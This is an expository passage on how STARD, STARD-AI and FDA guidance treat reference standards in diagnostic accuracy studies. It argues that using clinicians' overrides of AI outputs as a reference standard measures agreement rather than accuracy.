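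Under reporting guidelines, researchers should describe their reference standard, but the guidelines don't dictate what it should be. The original STARD, a widely used checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, says researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, justify the choice, and report whether the people applying it knew the result of the test under evaluation. STARD-AI extends the checklist to AI. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, says that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting guidance.

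An expert always sees the output before overriding it, so a study that used overrides as its reference standard would have to answer yes to the last question on that checklist. The answer would alert a careful reader to the problem, but the study would still comply with the checklist.

The FDA's 2007 guidance comes closest to requiring validation. It advises evaluators not to measure a test against a standard that incorporates the test's own result, and states that comparison with an imperfect standard shows agreement, not accuracy. An evaluator who applied this to an override log would report how often experts agreed with the AI, and would estimate the AI's accuracy only after checking the outputs experts accepted as well as those they overrode. But the guidance only makes recommendations about studies of diagnostic tests, so it does not oblige hospitals to audit their clinicians' everyday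 overrides.
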